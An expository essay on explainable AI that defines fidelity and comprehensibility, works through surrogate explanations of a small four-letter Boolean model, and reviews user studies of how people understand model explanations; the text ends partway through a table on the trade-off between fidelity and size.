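# Fidelity and comprehensibility in explainable AI, and what changes when the explanation is a set of examples

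## Models, explanations and what fidelity means

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine-learning research that tries to make the behaviour of models understandable to people. A machine-learning model takes an input, such as a patient's record or a loan application, and returns an output, such as a diagnosis or a decision. A learning algorithm has fitted the model to data, so nobody wrote down the rule that leads from input to output. An explanation is information about that rule in a form a person can use. Researchers mostly want explanations to have fidelity and comprehensibility. Fidelity is how accurately the explanation expresses the model's behaviour, and comprehensibility is how easy the explanation is to understand (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022, *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*). Improving one usually reduces the other.

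*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field's mathematical definitions, sorts explanations into functions that produce their own output for each input, scores for how much each feature of the input mattered, and sets of representative examples. A function gives the rule explicitly, but a person shown examples has to infer it, and the rule they infer may not match the model.

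### Black boxes, surrogates and the people who ask

A black-box model is one whose outputs a person can observe but whose workings they cannot see or cannot follow. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld, 2018) describes both situations. A company may sell access to an image-recognition model through an interface and keep the model itself hidden. Or a user may have every parameter of a deep neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units connected by numerical weights, and still be unable to interpret the numbers.

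Some models need no separate explanation. A person can read a short list of if-then rules directly, and Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) point out in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* that such a model guarantees fidelity by design, because the model is its own explanation. A black box needs a surrogate, a simpler model that serves as its explanation. The surrogate works differently from the black box, and Weld considers this the central difficulty of the approach, because the user has no obvious way to know whether the simplification hides an important detail.

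The right explanation also depends on who receives it. Markus and colleagues note that developers, system owners and end users, such as clinicians, differ in expertise and needs. Weld compares the situation to teaching physics to students who do or do not know calculus. A house buyer who was refused a mortgage wants to know something different from a data scientist debugging the credit model.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the whole model, while a local explanation covers a single decision. Weld compares a local explanation to a doctor giving the reasons for one patient's diagnosis without passing on all her medical knowledge. Local explanations can be simpler because they hold much of the input fixed. A global explanation can also account for a single decision, but Markus and colleagues warn that it will be less accurate than a local one.

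### Where the demand for fidelity came from

Fidelity became a standard requirement in the 1990s, in work on extracting rules from neural networks. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, argued that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some capability for explanation. Tickle, Golea and colleagues (1997), in *The truth is in there*, separated explaining a specific decision from explaining everything a network has learned, an early form of the distinction between local and global explanations.

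Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defined the task as taking a trained network and its training data and producing a description that is comprehensible and closely approximates the network's predictions. He required that domain experts be able to understand a method's output, that the output accurately model the network, that the method scale to large networks, and that it not depend on a special architecture or training procedure. He argued that training a network can make sense even when people want a comprehensible model, because on some problems networks predict better than the methods that produce readable rules, and some tasks call for kinds of function that few readable methods can represent.

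In *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree to imitate a trained network. A decision tree is a branching series of tests on the input that ends in an answer. TREPAN first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's outputs, so that the tree learns to copy the network rather than the original data. It then grows the tree one test at a time. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm runs short of data as the branches divide the examples among them, but TREPAN can generate new inputs and query the network for their labels. In the published experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each test. Because TREPAN treats the network as a black box, the same procedure would work on other opaque models.

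Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same classification, which is still the basic definition.

### A model with four letters

A very small model makes the definition easy to inspect. Its input is a set of letters from A, B, C and D. Each letter is present or absent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible inputs, from the empty set to ABCD. The model outputs yes when A and B are both present, or when C and D are both present, and otherwise it outputs no. In logical notation, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

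f = (A ∧ B) ∨ (C ∧ D)

Four inputs contain both A and B: AB, ABC, ABD and ABCD. Four contain both C and D: CD, ACD, BCD and ABCD. Since ABCD is on both lists, the model outputs yes on 7 of the 16 inputs and no on the other 9. Although anyone can read this formula, the exercise is to imagine a person who sees only inputs and outputs, or who finds the formula too long.

Write f(x) for the model's output on an input x, g(x) for the surrogate's output, and X for the set of inputs under consideration. Then

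fidelity of g = (number of inputs x in X with g(x) = f(x)) / (number of inputs in X)

The surrogate "A and B" outputs yes when both letters are present and no otherwise. It differs from the model on CD, ACD and BCD, where the model outputs yes because C and D are both present. It agrees on the other 13 inputs, so its fidelity is 13/16, or about 81%. A fidelity figure means little without a baseline, since a surrogate that always outputs no agrees with the model on 9 of the 16 inputs, or about 56%.

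### Which inputs count

The 81% depends on X. Subhash and colleagues write the general definition as a sum of disagreements over "a set of inputs of interest", which someone has to choose. The table gives the fidelity of the same surrogate, "A and B", for several choices of this set. Two rows use a local set, which consists of one input and the four others made by adding or removing a single letter.

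| Inputs counted | Agreement of "A and B" with the model |
|---|---|
| All 16 | 13/16 (81%) |
| The 8 inputs without D | 8/8 (100%) |
| The 7 inputs on which the model outputs yes | 4/7 (57%) |
| The 4 inputs that contain both C and D | 1/4 (25%) |
| ABC and its four neighbours | 5/5 (100%) |
| CD and its four neighbours | 2/5 (40%) |

The rule "A and B" is a perfect local explanation of the decision on ABC, but as a local explanation of the decision on CD it fails on CD itself. LIME, a widely used method for local explanation, softens this kind of neighbourhood by giving nearby inputs more weight than distant ones.

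Weights matter for global explanations as well, because real inputs are rarely equally common. Suppose each letter is present with probability p, independently of the others. The surrogate "A and B" disagrees with the model when C and D are both present and A and B are not, which happens with probability p²(1 − p²). At p = 0.5 this is 3/16, as before. The fidelity of "A and B" is lowest at p ≈ 0.71, where it is 75%. At p = 0.1 the probability of disagreement is below 1%, so fidelity rises to 99%. The surrogate that always outputs no also reaches 98% there, because the model rarely outputs yes. High agreement on a lopsided set of inputs may therefore only reflect how rare the interesting cases are.

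TREPAN weights its choices in a similar way while it builds a tree. For each node n, meaning a point in the tree where a further test could go, Craven and Shavlik compute

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. TREPAN expands the node with the highest product first. In the letter model, a tree whose only test is "are A and B both present?" sends 4 of 16 inputs to the yes branch, where it is always right, and 12 to the no branch, where it is right on 9. The no branch scores 12/16 × 3/12 = 3/16, which is exactly the surrogate's remaining error, and the yes branch scores zero. The next test belongs on the no branch, and a test for C and D there would bring the fidelity to 100%.

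Subhash and colleagues note that the loss can be any measure of the difference between two functions, including one that counts wrong yeses and wrong noes separately. All three errors of the surrogate "A and B" are noes where the model outputs yes. To someone who wants to know when the model will refuse a loan, this could matter more than the overall agreement of 81%.

### Agreement with the model and agreement with the truth

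Accuracy measures how often a model's output matches the correct answer, while fidelity measures how often a surrogate's output matches the model's, right or wrong. Suppose that in the letter world the correct answer is yes exactly when A and B are both present, and that the part of the rule about C and D is an error the model learned from bad data. The surrogate "A and B" then has an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 81%, while the full formula has an accuracy of 81% and a fidelity of 100%. No surrogate can score 100% on both, because on the input CD the model outputs yes but the correct answer is no.

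Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and proposed separating two goals that researchers had been pursuing under one name. Researchers who extract rules *using* a network want good rules about the world and should judge them by accuracy, while those who extract rules *for* a network want to understand that network and should judge them by fidelity.

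The TREPAN experiments contain instances of the dilemma. Craven and Shavlik reported these figures on held-out test data from four tasks:

| Task | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the tree | Fidelity of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a DNA task) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding regions in DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

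In each task the tree comes within three percentage points of the network's accuracy, so the four trees look about equally good by accuracy alone, but they differ a good deal as explanations. If a task has only two classes, then whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The share of cases on which both are wrong is therefore half of (network error + tree error − disagreement). For heart disease that is (15.5 + 18.2 − 5.9)/2 = 13.9%, so the tree reproduces about nine tenths of the network's errors. For promoters it is (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3)/2 = 3.75%, or about four tenths of the network's errors. On another 5.65% of the promoter cases, the network is wrong and the tree is right, which raises the tree's accuracy and lowers its fidelity. A biologist looking for promoters would welcome these corrections, but an auditor studying the network's mistakes would find fewer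 than half of them in the promoter tree.

### Agreement with what people expect

An explanation is plausible when it agrees with what its audience already believes. Plausibility is easy to mistake for fidelity, because the audience of a black box usually has only its own beliefs to check the explanation against. Weld summarises Lombrozo's psychological finding that people prefer explanations that are simple, general and consistent with their prior beliefs. They preferred a one-clause explanation to a longer one even when the longer one was more probable. Weld also cites Koehler's finding that merely presenting an explanation for a proposition makes people think the proposition is more likely to be true.

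An explanation can be faithful to a model and still look implausible, as in a medical case that Weld retells from Caruana and colleagues. Caruana and colleagues had trained a model to predict a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The model was readable, a sum of separate terms for single features and pairs of features, and one term *lowered* the predicted risk for patients with a history of asthma. This looks absurd to a physician, since asthma should raise the risk. When they checked the data, they concluded that asthma patients typically received prompt and aggressive treatment for lung problems, which the model had no feature for. A faithful explanation has to include the asthma term. Leaving it out would make the explanation more plausible, but would hide why the model could badly underestimate the danger to an asthma patient who had not received that treatment.

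So a faithful explanation of a flawed model will often look wrong, and the physician's surprise is useful. Weld asks whether an explanation system should aim to convince people or to educate them, and whether it should exploit human biases or protect people from them. Requiring fidelity makes sense only if the aim is to educate.

### The right outputs for the wrong reasons

Everything so far compares outputs, but many people also want an explanation to describe how the model arrives at its outputs. Researchers often use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" for both ideas. Subhash and colleagues define the property in words as capturing the model's true decision-making process, but when the explanation is a function, the formulas they collect compare outputs. They acknowledge that "we are simply comparing two functions to each other."

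Such a comparison can miss that a surrogate uses a letter the model doesn't use. For example, the inputs could include a fifth letter, E, that has no effect on the model's output but happens to be present in the available data exactly when A is. The data would still contain only 16 different inputs, and the surrogates "A and B" and "B and E" would give the same output on all of them. Both would have a fidelity of 13/16, although only "A and B" is built from letters that the model uses.

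The difference appears when an input contains E without A. On the input BE, the model outputs no and so does "A and B", but "B and E" gives yes. Over all 32 combinations of five letters, "A and B" still agrees with the model on 81%, while "B and E" drops to 20 of 32, or 62.5%. This too results from the choice of inputs, because a set in which two features always occur together cannot show which of them the model uses. TREPAN is partly protected from this problem while it grows a tree, because it generates extra inputs by drawing each feature's value separately and so can produce combinations that never occur in the data. The reported fidelity figures lack that protection because they come from ordinary test examples.

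Researchers have devised more direct tests for explanations that list important features. Subhash and colleagues change some features of the input and check whether the output changes. A false positive is a listed feature that makes no difference when changed, and a false negative is a feature that matters but isn't listed. In the explanation "B and E", E is a false positive, and A, C and D are false negatives. "A and B" has no false positives, but C and D are false negatives. Which kind of error is worse depends on the use. A loan applicant who acts on a false positive wastes effort, while a scientist looking for new hypotheses may accept some false positives to avoid missing anything.

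These tests can also miss features that matter. On the input ABCD, removing any single letter leaves one complete pair, so the model still outputs yes, and a test that removes one feature at a time would rate all four letters as irrelevant. Removing A and C together changes the output to no. Subhash and colleagues list whether to test features singly or as a group among the choices that distinguish one metric from another, and in this example that choice determines the result.

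A surrogate can use the same features as the model without following the same process. Consider the surrogate "at least three letters are present". Craven and Shavlik allow tests of this kind in TREPAN's trees and call them m-of-n tests, because they succeed when at least m of n listed conditions hold. The surrogate outputs yes on ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD and ABCD, and it differs from the model only on AB and CD. Its fidelity is therefore 14/16, or 87.5%, which is higher than that of "A and B". It also uses the same four letters as the model. But it leaves out the pairing of A with B and C with D, which is the model's whole structure, so somebody who believed it would wrongly expect the model to output no on AB.

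An explanation can match the model's output on every input without showing how the model computes it. The rule "(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D)" has the same output as the model on all 16 inputs, and so does a table with 16 rows. Someone who can only query the model cannot tell which of these it computes. This does not matter for predicting the model's outputs, since any of the three will do. But if the explanation is supposed to support a claim about the model's reasons, the evidence has to come from inside the model. Weld similarly holds that any explanation of an image classifier will be unfaithful if its maker has no access to the classifier's internal representation.

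### Soundness and completeness

A single percentage also does not distinguish an explanation that is wrong from one that leaves things out. Markus and colleagues split fidelity into soundness and completeness, following *Too much, too little, or just right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), a study of how explanations affect users' mental models. An explanation is sound if it is truthful to the model, and complete if it provides enough information to compute the model's output for any input.

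In the letter model, the statement "if A and B are both present, the output is yes" is perfectly sound because it holds on all 4 inputs it covers, but very incomplete because there are 16 inputs in total. Adding "if fewer than two letters are present, the output is no" extends the coverage to 9 inputs without introducing an error. The surrogate "A and B" from earlier covers all 16 inputs, because it outputs no whenever A or B is missing, but 3 of its outputs are wrong.

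| Explanation | Inputs covered | Correct among those covered |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B gives yes" | 4 of 16 | 4 of 4 |
| The same, plus "fewer than two letters gives no" | 9 of 16 | 9 of 9 |
| "A and B gives yes, anything else gives no" | 16 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| The full formula | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

People tend to confuse the first and third rows in conversation. A listener who is told that the model outputs yes when A and B are present may well assume that it outputs no otherwise, which turns a sound, incomplete explanation into a complete, unsound one. The fidelity that an evaluator computes for the original statement also depends on whether they make this assumption. The statement scores 4/16 if a missing answer counts as a disagreement and 13/16 if it counts as a no.

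Which shortfall does more harm is partly an empirical question. Kulesza and colleagues found that completeness mattered more for the people in their study, whose mental models improved when certain kinds of added information made the explanations more complete.

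## Comprehensibility: counting size and measuring effort

A more complete explanation covers more inputs, but it is usually longer and takes more effort to understand. Researchers can't observe that effort directly, so they either count parts of the explanation, such as its rules or the levels in its tree, or give the explanation to people and record how long they take, how many errors they make and how well they can predict the model's output. Counting is much easier because a computer can do it while building the explanation, but only experiments with people can show whether a smaller count means less effort.

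### What a count measures

A complexity measure counts parts of a model as a proxy for the effort of understanding it. *Comprehensibility of classification trees* (2014) gives as examples the number of leaves (end points) in a decision tree, the number of conjunctions (groups of conditions joined by "and") in a set of rules, and the number of connections in a neural network. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, the usual measure is the number of nonzero weights. LIME uses a penalty term that grows with the size of the surrogate.

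The same paper calls measures based on size alone over-simplistic, and the letter model shows one reason. Each of these explanations of it has a fidelity of 100%:

| Form of the explanation | Size |
|---|---|
| (A and B) or (C and D) | 4 letters in 2 groups |
| (A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D) | 8 letters in 4 groups |
| A decision tree that tests one letter at a time | 6 tests, 7 leaves |
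| A table of all inputs | 16 rows |

The tree tests A first. If A is present, it tests B, and if either letter is missing, it tests C and, if necessary, D. A person following the tree for a single input never sees most of it. They make an average of 2.6 tests across the 16 inputs. The table is the largest of the four explanations, but its user only has to find one row. Total size is therefore a poor guide to how much work it takes to answer one question, although it may be a better guide to how much work it takes to remember the whole explanation. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016), which draws on a survey of 98 questions with 69 respondents, proposes two measures based on the depth of the leaves and on branching. Depth reflects the path a reader follows more closely than the number of leaves does.

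Size counts also depend on the vocabulary an explanation can use. The surrogate "at least three letters are present" is short in English, but if an explanation may only list combinations, the same rule becomes "ABC, ABD, ACD or BCD", which has twelve letters. Which version is easier depends on whether the reader is more comfortable counting or looking things up.

A limit from memory research can give counts a psychological basis. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, recall a 1995 system for learning chess endgames that restricted each definition to about seven clauses, because the psychologist George Miller had estimated that short-term memory holds seven items, plus or minus two. But Miller's items are chunks, so the count that matters for memory depends partly on what the reader recognises as a unit. The string CIAFBINSA is nine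 letters to someone who sees only letters, but three chunks to someone who recognises the agencies. Similarly, the letter model's formula has four parts for a reader who takes the letters singly and two for a reader who has come to see "A and B" as a unit.

### Tables, rules and new concepts

The format of an explanation also affects effort. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave inexperienced users credit-scoring classification models as decision tables, trees or rules, and recorded the users' accuracy, response time and confidence in answering questions. Tables did best on all three measures. If tables are generally as bulky as the one for the letter model, counting entries would not predict this result. The result is not a general law about tables, since an earlier experiment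 with games found that users preferred trees.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, presented every explanation as a set of if-then rules and varied the contents. They wrote the rules by hand to resemble the output of a learning algorithm. Participants read that a machine-learning system had worked out the food preferences of individual aliens or, in a parallel version, the medicines that suited them. The invented setting kept prior knowledge from influencing the answers. Each question gave three observations about an alien. In the simulation task, participants used the rules to work out a recommendation. In the verification task, they judged whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and in the counterfactual task they judged whether changing one observation would change that answer.

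Lage and colleagues ran six experiments, three on food and three on medicine. In each domain, one experiment varied the length of the explanation (2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each output). Another varied the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5) and whether the explanation named each concept or wrote out its conditions wherever it occurred. The third varied how often the input conditions recurred, from 2 to 5 times. The researchers recruited 150 people for each experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. They kept 367 of these 900 people, mainly because they excluded everyone who could not answer a set of three practice questions correctly. The results therefore describe people who could already follow such rules.

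The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, among correct answers.

| Change to the explanation | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | +1.9 | +0.9 |

By these estimates, going from two lines to ten adds eight or nine seconds to a reader's response time, while going from one new concept to five adds about 24. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero. After correction for multiple testing, the effects of new concepts remained significant in both settings, but those of lines and output terms did so in only one. So effort does increase with size, but the rate depends heavily on how size is counted. Lage and colleagues point out that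 designers of rule-learning methods have worked to reduce overlap between rules, which is the kind of repetition that had little effect here.

The result for named concepts is the hardest to reconcile with measuring comprehensibility by length. In the letter model, naming would give "P means A and B. Q means C and D. The output is yes if P or Q." This shortens the final rule, and it would shorten the whole text of a long explanation that used P and Q many times. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds slower with names, although Lage and colleagues had expected names to save time. They suggest that named concepts may make an explanation harder to scan, or that resolving one long line is easier than resolving two short ones. Each named concept occurred only twice in the rules, so names might still save time if they were reused more.

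None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Participants had instructions to prioritize accuracy over speed, and they seem to have handled harder explanations by taking longer. An experiment that recorded only errors would have missed this extra effort. Counterfactual questions took between 9 and 21 seconds longer than simulation questions and produced more errors, so an explanation that is easy enough to use for predicting an output may still be hard to use for working out what would change it.

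### Predicting the model

Simulatability is a person's ability to predict the model's output on new inputs. It is measured like fidelity, but with the person's answers compared to the model's instead of the surrogate's. If the explanation is a surrogate, a person can score poorly either because they make mistakes applying it or because it differs from the model. For example, someone who correctly applies the surrogate "A and B" to the letter model still gets CD wrong. To measure the effort of understanding separately, an experimenter needs an explanation that matches the model exactly.

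Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, met this condition by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. In the main design, some participants had a model with two features (number of bathrooms and floor area), and others had one with eight. Some saw the model's weights ("clear"), while others saw only its predictions ("black-box"). The researchers chose ordinary test apartments for which both models made the same rounded predictions, so any differences between the groups on these apartments could only come from how the model was presented.

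The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without any model. The other groups practised on ten apartments, seeing the model's prediction for each, and then guessed what the model would predict for new apartments. The simulation error is |m − u|, where m is the model's prediction and u is the participant's guess. Participants with the clear two-feature model had the smallest average error. Those with the clear eight-feature model had the largest, even though the weights they saw described the model perfectly. Their error was larger than that of the black-box groups, who could only learn from examples of the model's predictions. In a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to the American median, the clear two-feature model again produced the smallest average error and the clear eight-feature model the largest. The researchers had predicted the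 advantage of the clear two-feature model, but they noticed the poor result for the clear eight-feature model only in a later analysis.

Being able to predict the model did not make people better at using it. On ordinary apartments, participants with the clear two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than participants with the eight-feature black box, although they would have made smaller errors by adopting the predictions. The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than those who could not.

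Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, with participants too busy with the weights to notice the odd apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the clear versions disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 participants, the disadvantage returned, except among those who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Both results fit the suspicion fairly well. They also show that simulatability cannot stand in for every benefit one might want from an explanation, since someone may predict a model's mistake accurately and still fail to recognise it as a mistake.

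### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

A stricter test is whether people do better with an explanation than they would by studying the cases alone. It goes back to Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, who reserved the term "ultra-strong machine learning" for systems whose learned rules measurably improve a person's own performance. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues turned this into an operational definition of comprehensibility in 2018, and Ai and colleagues used it to define the explanatory effect:

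explanatory effect = accuracy on new cases after studying the explanation − accuracy on new cases after studying the training examples unaided

In their notation this is E_ex(D, H, M(E)) = C_ex(D, H, M(E)) − C(D, H, E). D is the rule people are to learn, H is the group of people, E is the set of training examples, and M(E) is the theory the machine learned from those examples. C is the group's average accuracy without the explanation, and C_ex is its average accuracy with it. The explanation is beneficial if E_ex is positive and harmful if E_ex is negative.

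Suppose two groups study ten labelled inputs of the letter model, and one group also receives an explanation. If the group with the explanation then classifies five of the remaining six inputs correctly on average, and the other group four, the explanatory effect is 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. Unlike in the experiments with aliens and apartments, participants no longer have the explanation when they answer the questions, so the test measures what they have learned rather than how well they can look things up.

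Ai and colleagues first applied the test to noughts and crosses, but three trials gave no consistent results, probably in part because many adults already play it well. They therefore disguised it as the Island Game, which has the same structure but is won by controlling all three territories of an island or three instances of the same resource. A learning program produced rules for positions that the player can win in one, two or three of their own moves, and the researchers translated these rules into text and pictures. Participants answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions, and answered 15 more. During training, both groups saw which moves were right, but only one group also saw the explanations.

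The main comparison involved 58 people from Mechanical Turk, 29 who received explanations and 29 who learned alone. The researchers selected them from 90 because their initial scores were neither very high nor very low. For wins in one move, the explanation made no detectable difference. For wins in two, the group with explanations did better (p = 0.028). For wins in three, the groups started with similar scores, but the scores of those who received explanations fell after training (p = 0.005) and ended up lower than those of the people who had learned alone.

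To account for this pattern, Ai and colleagues proposed a "cognitive window" with two bounds. One concerns learning. They treat a person as searching through possible rules, and they estimate how many rules there are from the number of clauses n, the number of templates for building a clause m, the number of basic concepts p and the largest number of conditions in a clause j:

number of possible rules = mⁿ × pⁿ⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾

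The game used four templates, two basic concepts and at most two conditions per clause. This gives 1,024 possible rules with two clauses, about a million with four and about 34 billion with seven. A group's bound is the value of the formula at the largest number of clauses, n, that everyone in the group can comprehend. The window predicts that a theory from a larger space will be harmful. The explanation for wins in three moves had seven clauses, but the participants' written descriptions of their strategies suggested limits of two clauses for the Mechanical Turk sample and four for a group of students.

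The other bound is on the effort of applying a rule. A person applying a rule must hold intermediate results in mind, and Ai and colleagues estimate this effort by counting symbols. A variable scores 1, a constant scores 1 for each of its characters, and a statement scores 1 plus the total for its parts. A noughts-and-crosses board scores 10, one for the board and one for each of its nine squares. The score for a rule is the sum of everything a person must evaluate to reach an answer, and working out one legal move already scores 34. An explanation can be beneficial only if it scores lower than solving the problem with the minimum of knowledge, which here means knowing how to move and how to recognise a win.

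The explanation for winning in one move saves players no effort, since it only tells them to make a move that wins. The rule for winning in two is to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none, where a pair is two of the three positions needed for a win with the third still free. This rule is short enough to learn, and counting pairs takes less effort than looking ahead through the opponent's replies. The explanation for winning in three would also save effort for anyone who mastered it, but hardly anyone could. Ai and colleagues think participants picked up fragments of it and played worse with them than with their own methods.

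As a complexity measure, the window is more informative than a bare count of rules because its limit comes from people. The evidence for it is still thin. The limits of two and four clauses came from the same experiment that the window is meant to explain, so they were not predicted in advance. The student sample was too small to confirm anything, with nine people in the performance analysis and only two of them in the group without explanations. However, the finding of harm does not depend on the formulas, and it is enough to show that a correct explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation.

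### Feeling that one understands

The simplest way to involve people is to ask whether they found the explanation easy. Their answers sometimes agree with other measures. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, difficulty ratings closely followed response times, although people paid by the task may just dislike slow questions. In the first apartment experiment, participants were more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but this did not affect how closely they followed it, and the second experiment did not reproduce the difference in confidence.

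Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured felt ease and tested understanding together. Their 200 participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning, saw explanations of models that predicted a person's risk of chronic disease from up to seven features such as glucose level and body mass index. The models were small decision trees and logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. Because the explanations came directly from these readable models, low fidelity could not be the reason for a misunderstanding. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

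- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction for one person changes as two features vary
- a counterfactual, which gives a small change to a person's features that would have led to a different prediction
- the model itself, as a tree or an equation

For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". For example, the bar chart shows whether glucose is the most important feature, but not whether a higher body mass index raises the predicted risk, because importance doesn't indicate direction. The map doesn't show whether its two features matter more than the other five. Participants also reported their confidence and rated how easy the explanation was to understand.

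When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants answered correctly 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. They also rated the map and the bar chart as easier to understand, so felt ease was a reasonable guide to performance on these statements. They did much worse when the explanation did not give enough information. Even with the counterfactual, which had the best result, only 39% recognised that they could not infer the answer, little more than the third expected from random guessing. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average. Those who did well on the answerable statements were not noticeably better at recognising the unanswerable ones.

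On the settled statements, participants who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly. But on the open statements, for the bar chart and for the model itself, participants who had read too much into the explanation were more confident than those who had not.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that people over-generalise the explanations they find easy. Their data partly support this. Participants recognised the limits of the counterfactual, which they found hard, significantly more often than those of the two easy explanations. But they also found the model itself hard, and did not recognise its limits significantly more often than those of the easy explanations. Each kind of explanation was also tested with its own questions. The experiment does establish that people can understand the content of an explanation, find it easy and still draw conclusions that it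 does not support.

The opposite gap can also occur. Xuan and colleagues cite an experiment on university admissions by Cheng and colleagues, in which showing people the inner workings of an algorithm improved their tested understanding but not their own sense of understanding it. Finding out what readers can now predict therefore takes a test on new inputs, since a rating of ease is evidence about how reading the explanation felt.

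A bar chart for the letter model would have four equal bars, because the letters have interchangeable roles. The chart is correct and easy to read, but a reader might conclude from it that any two letters are enough for a yes. That rule agrees with the model on 12 of the 16 inputs and fails on AC, AD, BC and BD. Asking the reader to give the model's output on AC would reveal the mistake, while asking whether the chart was clear would not.

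## The trade-off when the explanation is a simplified model

A sentence about the pairs would stop readers of the bar chart from expecting a yes on AC, but it would also make the explanation longer. Weld writes that fidelity and comprehensibility "almost always conflict." His example is a neural network with millions of nodes. A complete trace of one prediction would be far too complex to understand, and any simplification of the trace sacrifices some faithfulness. Anyone building a surrogate therefore has to choose how much fidelity to give up for simplicity. Several methods express this choice as a formula, and the model with four letters is small enough that every option can be worked out.

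### Error plus complexity

The formula behind LIME, the method for local explanation, adds an error to a complexity. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of a single prediction as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the input whose prediction needs explaining, f is the model, and g is a member of G, a family of surrogates that people can read, such as linear models or small decision trees. The function πₓ(z) measures how close another input z is to x. L(f, g, πₓ) is the error g makes in imitating f, with inputs closer to x counting for more, and Ω(g) measures the complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero weights. "Argmin" means that the explanation ξ(x) is the g that minimizes the sum of L and Ω.

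To find a linear explanation, LIME first describes x as a list of components that mean something to a person, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. It deletes some of them at random, asks the model for its output on each altered input, and fits a linear model to the answers. The error is

L = sum over z of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z′ is the altered input described by its components. For Ω, Ribeiro and colleagues use a hard limit. The penalty is infinite if the surrogate has more than K nonzero weights, and zero otherwise, so the search looks for the smallest error within a budget of K components. They suggest that K could be as large as the user can handle, but keep it constant in their experiments.

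The input ABC of the letter model shows what the budget does. Deleting letters from it gives eight inputs, from the empty set to ABC, and the model outputs yes (1) on AB and ABC and no (0) on the rest. If all eight count equally and the linear model may include a constant, the smallest possible errors are:

| Budget K | Best linear surrogate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 × A | 1.0 |
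| 2 | −0.25 + 0.5 × A + 0.5 × B | 0.5 |
| 3 | the same, with a weight of 0 for C | 0.5 |

The first two letters each reduce the error by 0.5. The third doesn't reduce it because C has no effect on the output for these eight inputs. The error never reaches zero because a weighted sum cannot express the condition "both".

Other methods weigh complexity instead of capping it. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, build a global surrogate by minimising

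average disagreement between f and g + λ × Ω(g)

The number λ (lambda) sets the penalty for complexity. If λ is close to zero, a long surrogate is preferred to a shorter one even if it is only slightly more faithful. As λ rises, each extra rule has to remove more error to be worth including. The surrogates tested usually had between 5 and 30 rules. Agreement with the classifier was high at first and fell slightly as complexity grew, but it usually stayed above 80% on the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false positives.

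Running through all values of K or λ produces a series of surrogates, each the most faithful available at its size. Plotted as fidelity against size, they form a frontier. A surrogate below the frontier is a poor choice, because another of the same size is more faithful. Along the frontier, a surrogate can be more faithful only if it is larger.

### The frontier for four letters

For the letter model, the surrogate can be any formula built from letters with "and", "or" and "not". Its size is the number of letters in it. The table gives one of the best formulas at each size.

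| Letters | A best formula | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | always no | 9/16 (56%) |
| 1 | A | 11/16 (69%) |
| 2 | A and B | 13/16 (81%) |
| 3 | (A and B) or C | 13/16 (81%) |
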